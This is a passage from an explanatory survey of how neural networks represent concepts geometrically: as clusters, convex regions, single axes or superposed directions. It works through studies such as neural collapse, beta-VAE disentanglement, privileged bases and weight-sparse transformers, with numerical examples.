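Even so, Wu and Papyan found partial collapse when they compared models of up to 205 million parameters that differed in width, depth and length of training. With more scale and training, the clusters became tighter and the means spread more evenly over a sphere, which is the closest they can get to equal angles when there are too few dimensions. The models' predictions also agreed more often with the nearest-mean rule. The weight vectors did not line up any better with the class means, but their misalignment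 became more uniform across tokens.

Models with more collapse predicted unseen text better, even among models that differed only in their random seed. Model size therefore cannot fully explain the correlation, but the correlation does not show that clustering causes better predictions. These clusters group texts by their next token rather than by meaning, so "She opened the" and "He knocked on the" would belong together because "door" follows both. Other researchers have studied clusters based on meaning by fitting Gaussian mixtures, or sets of overlapping clouds, to language-model activations.

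### Convexity before the last layer

Tětková and colleagues looked for convex regions in earlier layers, and in models that had not yet learned the labels. They measured five models trained on unlabelled data, before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples. The examples were photographs in 1,000 classes, recordings of ten spoken digits, posts from 20 online discussion groups, wrist movements at four levels of activity, and images of eight types of blood cell. A class's region was the set of inputs that the model assigned to it. Before fine-tuning, the models could not assign inputs to classes, so the team trained a linear classifier on the last layer to do this.

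For their Euclidean measure, the team took two activations from the same class, marked ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between them, and ran each point through the remaining layers. The score is the share of these points that the model still assigns to that class.

Their graph measure instead uses paths through the data. The team linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path along these links between two members of a class. The score is the share of activations on that path that also belong to the class. A crescent-shaped region can score well on this measure but badly on the Euclidean one, because the path can follow the curve. The reverse can happen when a region contains two separate clumps of data and the space between them belongs to the same class.

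Graph convexity was well above the level for random labels in all five domains, and both measures generally rose with fine-tuning. In the blood-cell model, graph convexity levelled off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after, compared with 12 to 13% for random labels. The random-label baseline is easy to exceed, because any tendency of similar inputs to share a label raises the score.

The Euclidean score is 100% in the last layer of every such model, however well the model has learned, because the class scores there are weighted sums of the activation's coordinates. If "cat" has the highest class score at both ends of a line segment, it also has the highest everywhere in between. The Euclidean score is therefore informative only in earlier layers. Before fine-tuning, the first layer the team measured in the wrist-movement model already scored about 80%. In the text model, the Euclidean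 score rose sharply over the second half of the layers, while graph convexity hardly changed.

The link to learning is weaker. Classes whose regions were more convex before fine-tuning tended to have higher recall afterwards, meaning the model recognised a larger share of their examples. Tětková and colleagues call this association strong, although the correlation was only 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, so each measure accounted for about 5 or 6% of the variation in recall between classes. Lars Kai Hansen, who led the study, suggested that convexity could indicate a model's potential for particular tasks (Jensen, 2025, *Peeking inside AI brains*), but with correlations this low it would be a poor guide to any single class.

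The experiment also didn't directly test learning from a few examples. The text model, for instance, was fine-tuned on 10,000 labelled posts. A direct test would vary the number of examples and check whether convex classes need fewer. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for the comparison with human concepts. It found that convexity in vision transformers correlates with how well the models match human behavioural data.

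### Convex regions that directions can read

None of these measurements can show whether a network uses regions or directions, because directions also produce convex regions. If a network represents "large" by a direction and a threshold, the region for "large" is a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space is convex and would get a perfect Euclidean score. Several thresholds can mark out smaller convex regions, like the cells of the cube. A flat boundary can also separate any two convex regions that do not overlap.

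In the three-class example, one direction per class is almost enough to identify the class. The first coordinate is 1 for the cats' mean and −0.5 for the other two, so a threshold of 0.25 separates the cats from the other classes. This threshold and the nearest-mean rule disagree only about activations between the class means. For example, the activation (0.3, 0.6) passes the threshold for cats although the dogs' mean is nearer. A fully collapsed network would rarely produce such an activation, so the two rules would seldom disagree on ordinary inputs.

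The descriptions differ more clearly when a concept has limits on both sides. Lukewarm water is warmer than cold water and cooler than hot water, so no single temperature threshold can pick it out. A network would need two thresholds, or a prototype in the middle. Evidence for the region view therefore has to show that regions have limits on both sides, because a region can be convex without them.

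### Sums of convex mixtures

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose a version of the region view in which every region is bounded. They studied DINOv2, which divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector, also called a token.

Their proposal starts from attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. An attention head computes a value vector for each token and nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average of the value vectors. This average, called a convex mixture, lies in the convex hull of the value vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them. A layer applies a linear map to the output of each of its several heads and adds up the results.

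Suppose one head mixes (0, 0) and (2, 0) with weights 0.25 and 0.75, which gives (1.5, 0). Another head mixes (0, 0) and (0, 1) with weights 0.6 and 0.4, which gives (0, 0.4), so the sum is (1.5, 0.4). With other weights, the first head can reach any point on the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), and the second any point on the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The possible sums are exactly the points of a 2-by-1 rectangle, which is called the Minkowski sum of the two segments.

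The Minkowski representation hypothesis applies this picture to concepts. Under this hypothesis, each token is a sum of a few convex mixtures of landmarks called archetypes. For a patch that shows part of a rabbit, the mixture of animal archetypes might be close to "rabbit", the mixture of colours close to "brown", and the mixture of textures close to "fluffy". A concept is an archetype or the region around it, much as in Gärdenfors's theory, and a token expresses the concept more strongly the closer it is to that archetype.

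In simple cases this account allows the same activations as one based on directions. For example, the solid cube whose corners represent large red balls, small blue boxes and so on is the Minkowski sum of three segments, one for each attribute. The accounts differ because a direction has no end, while movement towards an archetype stops at the archetype itself. If the hypothesis is correct, steering should work up to that point and then push the activation away from anything the network normally produces. Fel and colleagues suggest, as an implication of the hypothesis rather than a result, that this could explain why steering with SAE directions stops helping, or even backfires, at high strengths.

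Directions describe DINOv2 fairly well. An SAE with a dictionary of 32,000 directions, using eight per token, explained more than 88% of the variation in the activations. Most of these directions were nearly at right angles to each other, but some formed tighter clusters than random directions would. Within a single image, the tokens also varied smoothly over a few dimensions, even after Fel and colleagues removed the information about each patch's position. Because of these patterns, they looked for an alternative to describing the activations with directions, and they offer three pieces of evidence for it.

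One test compared two kinds of path between tokens. Straight lines quickly moved away from real activations, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to them. But a path made of real tokens must stay near real tokens, and a straight line would also leave any curved surface. The result is also awkward for the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex regions is itself convex and so contains every straight line between its points. The two are compatible if different tokens use different sets of mixtures, or if real tokens fill only part of the sum, but then the test does not support the hypothesis over a curved surface.

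Fel and colleagues also found that about ten archetypes per image could reconstruct the tokens at least as well as the SAE, even under the strict constraint that each token be a convex mixture of them. But choosing ten points for one image is easier than building a dictionary for all images, and a few ordinary directions also capture most of the variation within an image. Archetypes also tended to be active in groups, as expected if each group forms its own mixture, but features that often occur together in photographs could produce the same pattern.

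The mathematical argument about attention is sound but does not fully support the hypothesis. It treats the value vectors as fixed, whereas a real head computes them from each image. The convex hull therefore changes from image to image, and its corners need not represent concepts that stay the same across images. The argument also applies to heads with random weights, just as a random ReLU network has polytopes. It leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which contribute to the same tokens. Fel and colleagues call their proposal a working hypothesis based on observations of one model, and they do not claim that it contradicts the view of concepts as directions.

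They have yet to show that the mixtures correspond to what individual heads do, for example that one head mixes colours and another mixes animals. The final activations are not enough to show this, because different sets of mixtures can allow exactly the same activations. For example, the 2-by-1 rectangle is the sum of a horizontal segment of length 2 and a vertical segment of length 1, but also of two horizontal segments of length 1 and the same vertical one. Researchers would have to record each head's attention weights and outputs to find out which mixtures the network uses.

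## One concept per dimension

If each concept has its own axis, a researcher could read a concept from one number and edit it by changing that number, which would make this the most convenient of the four arrangements. Researchers call a code disentangled if each axis follows one independent factor of the data, such as an object's size or colour. Rotating a latent space leaves its regions, directions and curves intact, but an axis that had one meaning becomes a mixture. The view that each concept has its own axis therefore needs a reason why training would favour the particular axes along which a network stores its numbers.

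Some neurons seem to represent a single concept. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers in 2015 and 2016 found neurons in recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time, that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or the length of a line, although nobody had trained the networks to have such neurons. But a few examples don't show that axes are special, because a search through other directions might find just as many that track a concept. Stronger evidence comes from networks designed to learn disentangled codes, and from experiments that compare a layer's original axes with rotated ones.

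### Variational autoencoders

An autoencoder compresses each input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from it. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder does not produce a single code. For each latent variable *j*, it produces a mean *μⱼ* and a variance *σⱼ*², and the model draws the variable's value at random from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. The decoder then reconstructs the input from these values. Training minimises

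reconstruction error + ½ Σⱼ (*μⱼ*² + *σⱼ*² − log *σⱼ*² − 1).

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. It is zero for a latent variable with exactly that distribution, but such a variable carries no information about the input. A latent variable with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01 adds about 2.3 to the loss. The term therefore penalises every latent variable whose value the encoder specifies precisely. After training, the model can generate new images by decoding random draws from the standard normal distribution.

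The beta-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number *β* greater than 1. This limits how much information the code can carry and pushes the codes towards the standard normal distribution, in which the latent variables are independent.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) explain in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that independence alone does not give each factor its own axis. For example, a code for faces might have separate latent variables for head angle, skin brightness and hair length. After a rotation, the first variable might be 0.75 times the angle plus 0.25 times the brightness plus 0.61 times the hair length. A standard normal distribution in several dimensions has the same spread in every direction, so the rotation does not change it, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation reconstructs every face equally well. If the encoder could use any normal distribution,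 the two codes would have the same loss.

A normal VAE encoder has less freedom because it produces one variance per latent variable and no correlations between them (a diagonal posterior). Its noise therefore always lines up with the axes. Rolínek and colleagues suspect that designers chose this form because it is easy to compute, but it also gives some rotations of the latent space a lower training loss than others.

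Their example is a decoder that turns two latent variables, *x* and *y*, into three outputs: 4*x* + *y*, −3*x* + *y* and 5*x* − *y*. Noise in *x* adds 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 times its variance to the squared error, while noise in *y* adds only 1² + 1² + 1² = 3 times its variance. When both variances are far below 1, they affect the KL term almost entirely through their product. If that product is fixed at 0.0001, the error is smallest, at 0.245, when the variance is about 0.0024 for *x* and 0.041 for *y*.

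Rotating the code by 45 degrees and adjusting the decoder to match changes the factors from 50 and 3 to 30.5 and 22.5. The lowest possible error is then 0.524, more than twice as high as before the rotation. Both coordinates now carry part of *x*, so the encoder can no longer encode the less important one less precisely. The best rotation is about five degrees from the original axes, with an error of 0.232. At that angle, the two latent variables change the output in perpendicular directions.

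Rolínek and colleagues prove that the same holds around each data point for non-linear decoders. The noise pulls the latent variables towards the principal axes of the data, the perpendicular directions that account for the most variation. The researchers tested this explanation by training a beta-VAE whose encoder could also produce correlated noise, which should remove the pull. The table shows results for dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes that vary in position, size and orientation.

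| Model | Disentanglement score (0 to 1) | Departure from perpendicular effects |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| Beta-VAE with correlated noise | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 1.62 |

Allowing correlated noise removed most of the beta-VAE's advantage, as the explanation predicts. But even the beta-VAE's best score was far from 1. This may be because the pull favours factors that differ in how strongly they affect the pixels, regardless of what they mean to people. If two factors have equally strong and perpendicular effects, as the horizontal and vertical positions of a shape might, every rotation of the pair gives the same error, so the axes can settle at any angle.

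### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that no method can find the right axes for every dataset from unlabelled data alone. The simplest case has two independent factors, size *s* and colour *c*, each with a standard normal distribution. Define

*u* = (*s* + *c*)/√2 and *v* = (*s* − *c*)/√2.

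Both *u* and *v* have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are also independent standard normal variables. One generator could sample *s* and *c* and render an object with that size and colour. Another could sample *u* and *v*, compute *s* = (*u* + *v*)/√2 and *c* = (*u* − *v*)/√2, and render the object in the same way. The two generators produce exactly the same distribution of images, so nobody can tell from the images alone which one made them. A code with one axis for *s* and one for *c* is perfectly disentangled if the first generator made the images, but mixes *u* and *v* on each axis if the second did.

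The proof extends this to any number of independent factors with any continuous distributions. It converts each factor to its percentile and then to the normal value at that percentile. It then rotates these normal values together so that every coordinate mixes all the factors, and reverses the two conversions. The new variables have the same distribution as the original factors, but each depends on all of them.

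The theorem is compatible with the tendency of VAEs to align their latent dimensions with principal axes. The form of a VAE's noise makes training favour some codes over others, but the theorem implies that the favoured codes must be wrong for some datasets. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement requires inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies towards some solutions, and that these must suit the data.

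"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" tested how well the preferences built into existing methods suit common image datasets. The study trained more than 12,000 models, covering six VAE-based methods, six strengths of the penalty each method adds, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A model with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

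Researchers could not reliably identify the runs that happened to disentangle well without using labels, because no label-free measure, including reconstruction error, tracked disentanglement consistently. Choosing the settings that had worked best on another dataset did at least as well as a random choice in only 59.3% of trials. More disentangled codes also did not reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples, although few of the models had disentangled the factors well enough for a fair test. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

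Later work has looked for assumptions that restore a unique answer. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* by Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) mentions two. One is that the distribution of the factors depends on another variable, which the method can observe. The other is that the factors are not normally distributed and the generator preserves small distances. For example, if size and colour are uniformly distributed, their possible values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, which is a different distribution. The theorem's construction can map the square onto itself only by stretching some parts and squeezing others, which the assumption about distances forbids.

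A few labels can also help fix where concepts sit in a latent space. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* describes an autoencoder that compresses each colour into a code of four numbers. During training, the experimenters labelled pure red as "red" only about half the time, and pulled anything with that label towards a chosen point. Other penalties drew vivid colours towards a plane and spread the codes over a sphere. Red ended up near its chosen point and formed a colour wheel with the other hues. Once the hues form a circle, fixing one hue's position prevents the circle from rotating within its plane, although a mirror image is still possible. However, colour has an unusually simple geometry, and it is unclear whether one label would organise a language model's concepts as neatly.

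### Rotating trained networks

Most networks have no penalty for mixing factors, so their neurons are a better test of whether training favours axes on its own. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier trained to recognise places. Each unit produces a map of where in the image it responds. The researchers marked the areas where a unit's response was in its top 0.5% and compared these with human labels for 1,197 visual concepts, such as lamps, wheels and textures. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the total area covered by either the unit or the label.

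They then applied a random rotation to the layer and repeated the count. The rotated layer contains the same information, but its axes matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Earlier researchers had reported that random combinations of units were as interpretable as single units, which would mean that rotation causes no loss. A longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant loss in both networks it rotated.

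The experiment shows that AlexNet's own axes are much better than random ones, but not that they are the best available. An overlap of 4% is also a lenient threshold. The method counts only the best-matching concept for each unit, so a unit with two unrelated uses can count as a detector for one of them. Still, people judged 194 of the 256 units interpretable.

Networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations, had far fewer detectors but slightly higher accuracy. Bau and colleagues suggest that the rescaling lets the axes rotate more easily during training. Tripling the layer's width increased the number of detectors, but widening it further added few new concepts.

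Single units can control images as well as detect things in them. Researchers found this in StyleGAN2, an image generator that scales the features at each layer using many numbers, called style channels. They named the space of these channels StyleSpace and found that changing one channel can alter a single attribute of a face while leaving the rest of the picture almost unchanged.

### Special axes in the residual stream

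A few coordinates in a transformer's residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other, even though nothing in the architecture singles out the stream's axes and so there is little reason to expect them to be meaningful. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied this in a language model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-coordinate stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes took extreme values.

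Measuring the kurtosis of each activation can detect special axes without a chosen threshold. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the activation's coordinates divided by the square of their average square, after subtracting the mean. If features point in random directions, the coordinates should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. If one coordinate out of 1,280 held the whole activation, the kurtosis would be close to 1,280. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, and randomly rotating them brought it down to almost exactly 3.

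To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues replaced the transformer's normalisation step, which depends slightly on the axes, with one that does not, but the extreme values remained. Rounding errors also seemed an unlikely cause, because rotating the finished model's weights barely affected its predictions. They also trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers that read from it and write to it. This model performed as well as the original, and extreme coordinates appeared in the axes the layers used for their calculations, while the stream had a kurtosis of about 3.

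That left Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights during training. Adam scales each weight's update according to that weight's recent gradients, so its behaviour depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues only tentatively identified Adam as the cause, but a later experiment, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports their explanation. In a model with 12 million parameters, the special axes disappeared when the experimenters replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent, which does not scale each weight's update separately.

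Training can therefore create special axes where the architecture has none. This only weakly supports the idea that each axis represents one concept, because an axis can have extreme values without representing anything a person would recognise. The models with rotated streams worked just as well, so the special axes seem to be a side effect of training.

### When separate neurons are cheaper

Whittington and colleagues offer a reason why neurons might come to represent single factors. They consider neurons whose activity cannot be negative, like those in the brain or after a ReLU, in a network that keeps its total activity low. Suppose two independent factors, *e*₁ and *e*₂, each range from −1 to 1, and two neurons mix them:

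*z*₁ = 0.8*e*₁ − 0.6*e*₂ + *b*₁

*z*₂ = 0.6*e*₁ + 0.8*e*₂ + *b*₂

The lowest value of 0.8*e*₁ − 0.6*e*₂ is −1.4, so *b*₁ must be at least 1.4 to keep the neuron's activity from going negative. The same is true of *b*₂. If each neuron instead represents one factor, a bias of 1 is enough. Both codes carry the same information and vary by the same total amount, but rotating the code towards the axes saves energy because it reduces the sum of the squared biases from 3.92 to 2.

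Whittington and colleagues prove that, for independent factors and codes that depend on them linearly, the nonnegative code that uses the least energy has at most one factor per neuron. This also holds when the network receives only a mixture of the factors, provided the mixing keeps them perpendicular and the readout weights have a fixed total size. The published version of the second theorem omitted some necessary assumptions, which they later added. In their simulations, small linear networks separated six factors only when activity was nonnegative and both activity and weights were penalised. A penalty that encouraged sparse activity did not have the same effect. In deep networks with non-linear data, only the later layers separated the factors. Adding a ReLU also improved beta-VAEs.

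Real factors are rarely independent. Tall people tend to be heavy, and snow tends to come with cold weather. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that correlation matters less than whether the factors can take their extreme values together. Suppose one neuron adds two factors, each with a mean of 0 and a minimum of −1. If both can be at their minimum at once, the neuron needs a bias of 2. Its squared bias is 4, compared with a total of 1² + 1² = 2 for two separate neurons, so separate neurons are more efficient. If the sum never falls below −1, a bias of 1 is enough, and mixing is more efficient. As long as the factors are uncorrelated, the switch comes at a bias of √2, or about 1.41. Separate neurons are therefore still more efficient when only a small corner is cut off the range of combinations, so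 that the lowest sum is −1.5.

Dorrell and colleagues derived an exact condition for when a linear network's best code represents variables separately rather than mixing them. The condition also accounts for correlations. They built a dataset in which removing a single data point changed the best code from separate to mixed. Non-linear networks followed the same pattern in their experiments. In one experiment, the network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output which of nine areas contained the pixel and where in that area it was. Removing extreme combinations of these two variables from the training data caused the hidden neurons to mix them. Removing combinations from the middle, or making the variables just as dependent while keeping the extremes, had less effect. An image autoencoder that restricts each axis to a set of fixed values behaved similarly.

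The theory also fits two puzzling experiments on the brain's grid cells, which track an animal's position. In one, rewards were always at fixed places, so many combinations of position and reward never occurred, and the rewards distorted the cells' map of space. In the other, the cells continued to represent position alone. Animals in that experiment also spent time searching for randomly placed rewards, which made every combination possible.

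The condition suggests that many neurons in language models should be mixed, since many combinations of concepts never occur in text. This extrapolates beyond the theory, which assumes more neurons than factors and an exact reconstruction of every factor. A language model may have far more concepts than neurons, in which case some neurons have to help represent several.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

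Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common, and researchers call them polysemantic. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In language models, the inputs that activate a single neuron often have no obvious connection, which is the main evidence against the view that each dimension represents one concept. A common explanation is that these networks store concepts as overlapping directions, so each neuron contributes to several concepts.

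Some neurons that appear to mix concepts may represent only one. Bau and colleagues found a unit in another classifier, GoogLeNet, that responded to white ellipsoids and to jets, and they regarded it as detecting something the two have in common. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron represented only one object. To an observer who knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third would seem to respond to a mixture of both. A neuron can therefore look polysemantic because the researcher's list of concepts is incomplete. I find it hard to see how this could explain cats and cars, though, and a concept that people can describe only as "cats' faces or car fronts" would lack the simplicity that made axes attractive.

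### Weight-sparse transformers

If mixed neurons result from the way networks are trained, different training should produce fewer of them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

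This makes the axes of the residual stream special. A neuron needs only one non-zero weight to read a concept from one coordinate, but it needs 100 if a rotation spreads the concept over 100 coordinates. With so few non-zero weights available, training should strongly favour keeping each concept on a few axes.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest part of the network that could do each task with every other unit frozen at its average activity. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit's few units from an otherwise intact model severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the model relied on them.

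One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer has one neuron that is active for any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has nine connections.

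A single dimension can hold a graded quantity as well as a yes-or-no concept. Another circuit, which determines whether the model closes one list or two, detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over the preceding text and stores the result in one coordinate of the residual stream. The size of that number shows how deeply the lists are nested, and a later attention head applies a threshold to it. Because the circuit takes an average, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and lead the model to close too few brackets. Their tests confirmed this, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

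Some mixing remained in the sparse models. Some neurons had one meaning within a task but others elsewhere, and in harder tasks concepts were often spread over several units that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the comparison to single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, while those in dense models generally cannot.

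The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. At a given size, a sparser model is more interpretable but worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones.

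To learn about dense models, researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. They then changed the coordinate that distinguishes single from double quotes in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The bridge to the dense model is linear, so changing one coordinate in the sparse model moves the dense model's activation along a fixed direction, which can combine many of the dense model's axes.

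## Concepts as directions spread across many dimensions

If a network uses distributed representations, we would expect to find neurons with mixed meanings. The argument for such representations goes back to the 1980s and at first concerned how much a network can learn from a few examples.

### Why share units between concepts

In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart compared distributed codes with local ones, which give each item its own unit. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. With a local code, training changes only the connections of the chimpanzee unit, so the network's guess about gorillas doesn't change. With a distributed code, chimpanzees and gorillas activate many of the same units, so training also raises the network's estimate that gorillas like onions. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions,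 it mainly corrects the connections of the units common to all apes, while the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes keep their association with liking onions.

Bengio and colleagues showed that sharing features reduces the number of parameters needed, and they point out in *Representation Learning* that it also reduces the number of training examples. A learner that relies on nearby examples needs one for every twist in the function it is learning, and the number of twists can grow exponentially with the number of interacting factors. With shared features, every example helps to set every threshold, which is why the cube's thresholds also worked for the corner left out of training.

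Sharing units can make a code more precise. Hinton and colleagues imagined *n* units that each respond to any point within a distance *r* of their centre, in a space of *k* dimensions. As a point moves along a line, the set of active units changes whenever the point enters or leaves one of these zones. The number of changes is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1), so larger zones allow the code to distinguish more positions. An edge in a three-dimensional scene has six dimensions of position, orientation and length, so doubling the radius makes its code 2⁵ = 32 times as precise. The method fails when several points fall within the same zones at once, because the active units no longer show which points are present, so it suits things that rarely occur together.

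### When the parts do not settle the whole

Shared features help only if the properties of a combination follow from its parts. Hinton and colleagues gave an example in which they do not. Among the strings that start with *w* or *l*, continue with *i* or *e*, and end with *g* or *f*, only "wig" and "leg" are words. A network with one unit per letter might decide whether a string is a word by adding up a weight for each letter. But "wig" and "leg" together contain the same letters as "weg" and "lig", so the two pairs have the same total score. If both words score above the threshold, at least one of the non-words must too.

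Adding one unit for the pair "wi" and another for "le" solves the problem. This makes the code more local, but much less so than giving every string its own unit. A related problem arises when two objects are present at once. If a network represents a red ball and a blue box by switching on "red", "ball", "blue" and "box", it produces the same activation for a blue ball and a red box.

Linking the spelling of words to their meaning is a harder case, because words with similar spellings, such as "cat" and "can", can have unrelated meanings. Hinton and colleagues showed that a network can do this without a separate unit for each word. In their scheme, each unit in a middle layer responds to a set of words and supports every element of meaning that any of those words has. An element switches on only if all the active units support it. Suppose each word activates ten units, each unit responds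 to 40 words, and a given element belongs to 1% of words. The chance that one unit supports an element the word lacks is 1 − 0.99³⁹, or about 0.32, and the chance that all ten do is about 0.000013. With these numbers, the layer has a quarter as many units as there are words.

A distributed code can therefore store arbitrary facts in fewer units, but in such cases it doesn't help the network generalise. Sharing units between words still affects the errors the network makes. Hinton and colleagues trained a network on 20 made-up words and then removed single units from the middle layer. No word was lost, but several became slightly less reliable. The network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and 83 of them were exactly the meaning of a different word.

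Olah (2023), in a note also called *Distributed Representations*, separates the two benefits. Composition means having features such as "green" and "square" that combine freely, which lets a network generalise to new combinations. Superposition means packing in more features than there are neurons. There is a trade-off between the two. With *m* on-off neurons, a network can store only *m* features if every combination of them may occur, but exponentially many if only one occurs at a time. For example, four neurons can give each of sixteen coloured shapes its own pattern, but a linear probe then cannot pick out most of the colours. The compromise is to use features that can combine but rarely do, a condition that coarse zones also require.

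### The linear representation hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the modern version of the direction view its usual form. Each feature *i* has a direction *Wᵢ*, and when several features are present with strengths *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the activation is

*x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

Only the step that adds a concept to the activation has to be linear. Whether a sentence is sarcastic may depend on its words in a complicated way, but once the network has detected sarcasm, it adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by the strength of the sarcasm.

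Elhage and colleagues offered three reasons to expect networks to represent concepts as directions. A neuron that matches its input against a template gives a larger output for a better match, so its output already measures strength along a direction. The next layer begins with weighted sums, so it can read a direction in one step, whereas it would need further layers to unpack most other formats. Directions also allow the generalisation that Hinton and Bengio described. These reasons explain why linear codes would be convenient, but a network could still benefit from using another format for particular concepts.

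Lee and colleagues' survey distinguishes strong and weak forms of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form is that networks represent all the features they use as directions, and the weak form is that they represent some of them this way. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the circular representation of weekdays in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). The weak form is almost certainly true, but it is little help in predicting whether a network represents an untested feature as a direction.

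Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, distinguish the direction along which a network writes a concept from the direction that reads it back. Suppose "sky" adds (1, 0) to an image model's activation and "boat" adds (0.6, 0.8). If we read sky by taking the dot product of the activation with (1, 0), boat adds 0.6 to the result. The vector (1, −0.75) reads sky correctly, because it gives 1 for sky and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for boat. But it is a poor choice for steering, because adding it to an activation raises sky by 1.56 and also lowers boat by 0.94. A probe looks for a vector that reads a concept, so its direction need not be the one that changes only that concept.

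### Five features in two dimensions

A linear reading can completely remove the overlap between two concepts in two dimensions, but it cannot do so when there are more concepts than dimensions. Superposition then needs a non-linear function. Elhage and colleagues studied small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. To recover each feature, these networks take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, add a bias and apply a ReLU.

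For five features in two dimensions, the best arrangement can be a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. If every direction has length 1, the overlap is cos 72° = 0.31 between neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 between features that are not neighbours. When only feature 1 is present, at full strength, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. Adding a bias of −0.31 before the ReLU also brings the two small positive readings to zero, which leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and nothing for the others. The network can make up for the lost 0.31 by lengthening its directions slightly.

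The table gives the readings after the bias and the ReLU for three inputs.

| Features present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network correctly identifies two neighbouring features when they occur together. But when features 1 and 3 occur together, they nearly cancel, and the network detects neither and instead outputs feature 2, which lies between them. How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the rest, two or more occur together in only 2.3% of inputs. If each is present in half of inputs, this rises to 81%.

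The training results matched this reasoning. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

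When five features are arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, at least four of them lie at least partly along each axis, however the pentagon is rotated. This is how superposition would produce polysemantic neurons. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a language model with a few thousand dimensions could in principle hold far more than a few thousand concepts.

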